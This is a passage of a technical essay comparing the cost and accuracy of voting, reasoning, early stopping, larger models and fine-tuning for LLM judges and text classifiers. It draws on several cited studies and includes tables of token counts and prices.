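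The rubric's 95.3% on Safety is harder to trust. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and in the one for dangerous requests they told the judge that refusing is correct. A judge in real use would have to determine that without being told. They also report that rubrics consistently did best on Safety across model sizes, but the 0.6B model scored 44.0% with a rubric and 47.8% without one.

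Thinking also made the 4B judge more consistent, which average accuracy doesn't measure. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, the judge kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. When another model had padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. On a sample covering 23 language settings, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, again with no gain on ordinary chat. The study gives no uncertainty estimates and tests no model larger than 4B, so it doesn't show how much thinking would help a current frontier judge.

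### Counting the whole cost

Comparisons of this kind can go wrong if they leave out discarded work. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated eight answers per question with eight open models. They compared a vote over all eight with a vote over only the first to finish, and with the longest answer. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond and average tokens across that benchmark and three mathematics contests:

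| Model | Vote of eight | First to finish | Longest | Vote tokens | First-to-finish tokens, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 54.0 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 45,400 | 4,300 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 58.1 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 31,600 | 900 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 32,000 | 5,900 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 106,000 | 10,400 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.2 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 89,600 | 3,900 |
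| Qwen3-235B | 70.7 | 71.2 | 64.1 | 35,800 | 16,700 |

For QwQ-32B, stopping early seems to lower accuracy by half a point and save perhaps 28% of the tokens, rather than the reported 90%. The reported figure apparently leaves out the unfinished answers. All eight answers were running until the stopping point, which came after 9,600 tokens on average, so together they used up to 76,800 tokens. The same correction cuts GPT-OSS-120B's saving from 82% to about 25%.

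Voting and picking the longest answer use the same compute, since both need all eight answers in full. The vote was more accurate on GPQA Diamond for all eight models. But with 198 questions, each question is worth about half a point, so differences such as DAPO-32B's 1.1 points between the vote and the first answer to finish could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a large vote when compute is plentiful, but these results don't include the accuracy of one ordinary answer, so they don't show how much the vote improves on it.

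Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, say a comparison should count all the work of generating answers, scoring them, deciding when to stop and choosing the result, including any work that the system throws away. They distinguish two designs. The first applies several selection rules to the same saved answers, which isolates the effect of the rule but can't measure savings from stopping early. Measuring those savings requires the second design, which runs each method from start to finish on its own budget.

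Their released data, with 1.4 million sampled answers, allow a rough comparison between longer reasoning and more votes. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has three effort settings, which they tested on 186 competition mathematics problems:

| Effort | Tokens per answer | One answer | Vote of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,781 | 32.9% | 45.7% |
| Medium | 12,341 | 62.8% | 80.1% |
| High | 37,264 | 73.0% | 85.5% |

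A vote over eighty low-effort answers used about 142,000 tokens per problem and was 17 points less accurate than one medium-effort answer, which used a twelfth as many tokens. The vote counted different ways of writing the same number as different answers, which lowered its score somewhat but probably doesn't account for the 17 points. The gap would be smaller in classification tasks where reasoning adds little. But in Guo and colleagues' text classification results, one long reasoning chain also did at least as well as a vote and used fewer tokens.

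### Stating the protocol and the uncertainty

A report has to give a system's selection rule, prompt, temperature, length limit and treatment of ties, because a method's name isn't enough to show what the system does. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking write 80 answers to each of 120 other mathematics problems. A vote was right on 78.3% of the problems, compared with 75.6% for a single random answer. Choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability was right on only 65.8%.

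It also has to specify how unreadable answers are scored. In the same study, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1% on MMLU-Pro. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so most of the model's answers probably had no usable option letter. More reasoning or more votes could seem to help such a model just by producing more letters that the scoring code can read.

gpt-oss-20b at high effort answered each of 3,600 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA 80 times. Its answers were right 45.0% of the time, and at least one of the 80 was right on 81.9% of the questions. The second figure is a poor guide to what a vote could achieve, because 80 random guesses among ten options would almost always include the right one. The model was right every time on 341 questions and wrong every time on 650. A vote could therefore make a difference on at most 72% of the questions,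 and the study doesn't report whether it would raise or lower accuracy.

More answers per problem also can't make up for a small test set. On the 186 mathematics problems, Hariri and colleagues had a second model score all 80 low-effort answers to each problem and took the highest-scoring one. Accuracy was 58.1%, but the 95% interval still ran from 51% to 65%. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for the variation from generating new answers.

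If voting corrects 3% of a classifier's labels and introduces errors in another 2%, accuracy rises by one point. With 200 labelled texts, the 95% interval around that gain is about three points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way takes roughly 1,900 texts, and the developer needs to run both methods on the same texts.

### Buying a larger model instead

Anthropic describes its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as suited to classification. Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token and Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much. Under the assumptions of the worked budget, with each model's own caching discount, a million texts would cost:

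| Method | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | $32.50 | $650 | $1,300 |
| 20 cached examples | $44.50 | $770 | $1,540 |
| One reasoning path | $182.50 | $3,650 | $7,300 |
| Ten votes, sharing one input | $1,555 | $31,100 | $62,200 |

Ten votes from Haiku cost almost exactly as much as one direct answer from Opus with 20 examples in the prompt. For a developer using Sonnet, moving up to Opus doubles the price, which is much less than the cost of adding a reasoning path. For a developer using Haiku, adding a reasoning path costs less than moving up to Sonnet, even if Sonnet answers directly. OpenAI's two cheaper GPT-6 models, Luna and Sol, have the same price gap.

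In text classification tests, using a larger model has mostly raised accuracy more than voting with a smaller one. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 answering directly beat the votes of all four small models on every dataset, and it used about a seventh as many tokens as Qwen3-8B's votes. In Zou and colleagues' tests, one answer from GPT-4o beat ten votes from GPT-4o-mini by 9 points, although those votes involved no reasoning.

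Size is no guarantee, however, since Qwen3-8B's votes beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2's direct answers on irony.

The judge study lets us compare a larger model with reasoning at more closely matched compute. We can't use the study's own compute figures for this because they count the same input compute for all three models, even though a larger model does more work per token. If compute is proportional to model size, the 4B judge without thinking uses about 2.4 times as much compute as the 1.7B judge without thinking, and turning on thinking multiplies the 1.7B judge's compute by 1.8. The 4B judge without thinking averaged 79.1% accuracy, and the 1.7B judge with thinking averaged 77.9%. The 4B judge scored 12.5 points higher on Safety but 9.9 points lower on Reasoning.

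### Buying labels and training a classifier

Fine-tuning has mostly one-off costs, for labels and training, while the cost of voting grows with every text. In the worked budget, replacing 20 cached examples with ten votes on Haiku adds about $1,510 per million texts. At an invented price of 50 cents per label, that would buy about 3,000 labels. For 10,000 texts, the difference is about $15, or 30 labels, which would be more useful as examples in a prompt than as training data.

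Training can produce far larger gains on classification than voting ever has. Qwen3-4B, for example, gained 54 points on medical coding from training, but that test did not compare training with voting at equal cost.

Training can also raise one measure while lowering another. When Chegini and colleagues' safety classifier answered directly, fine-tuning raised its recall at a 1% false-positive rate but lowered its accuracy at the default threshold.

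Developers may have to train and host an open-weight model themselves, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. A classifier that handles a few thousand texts a month may never earn back the added engineering and server costs.
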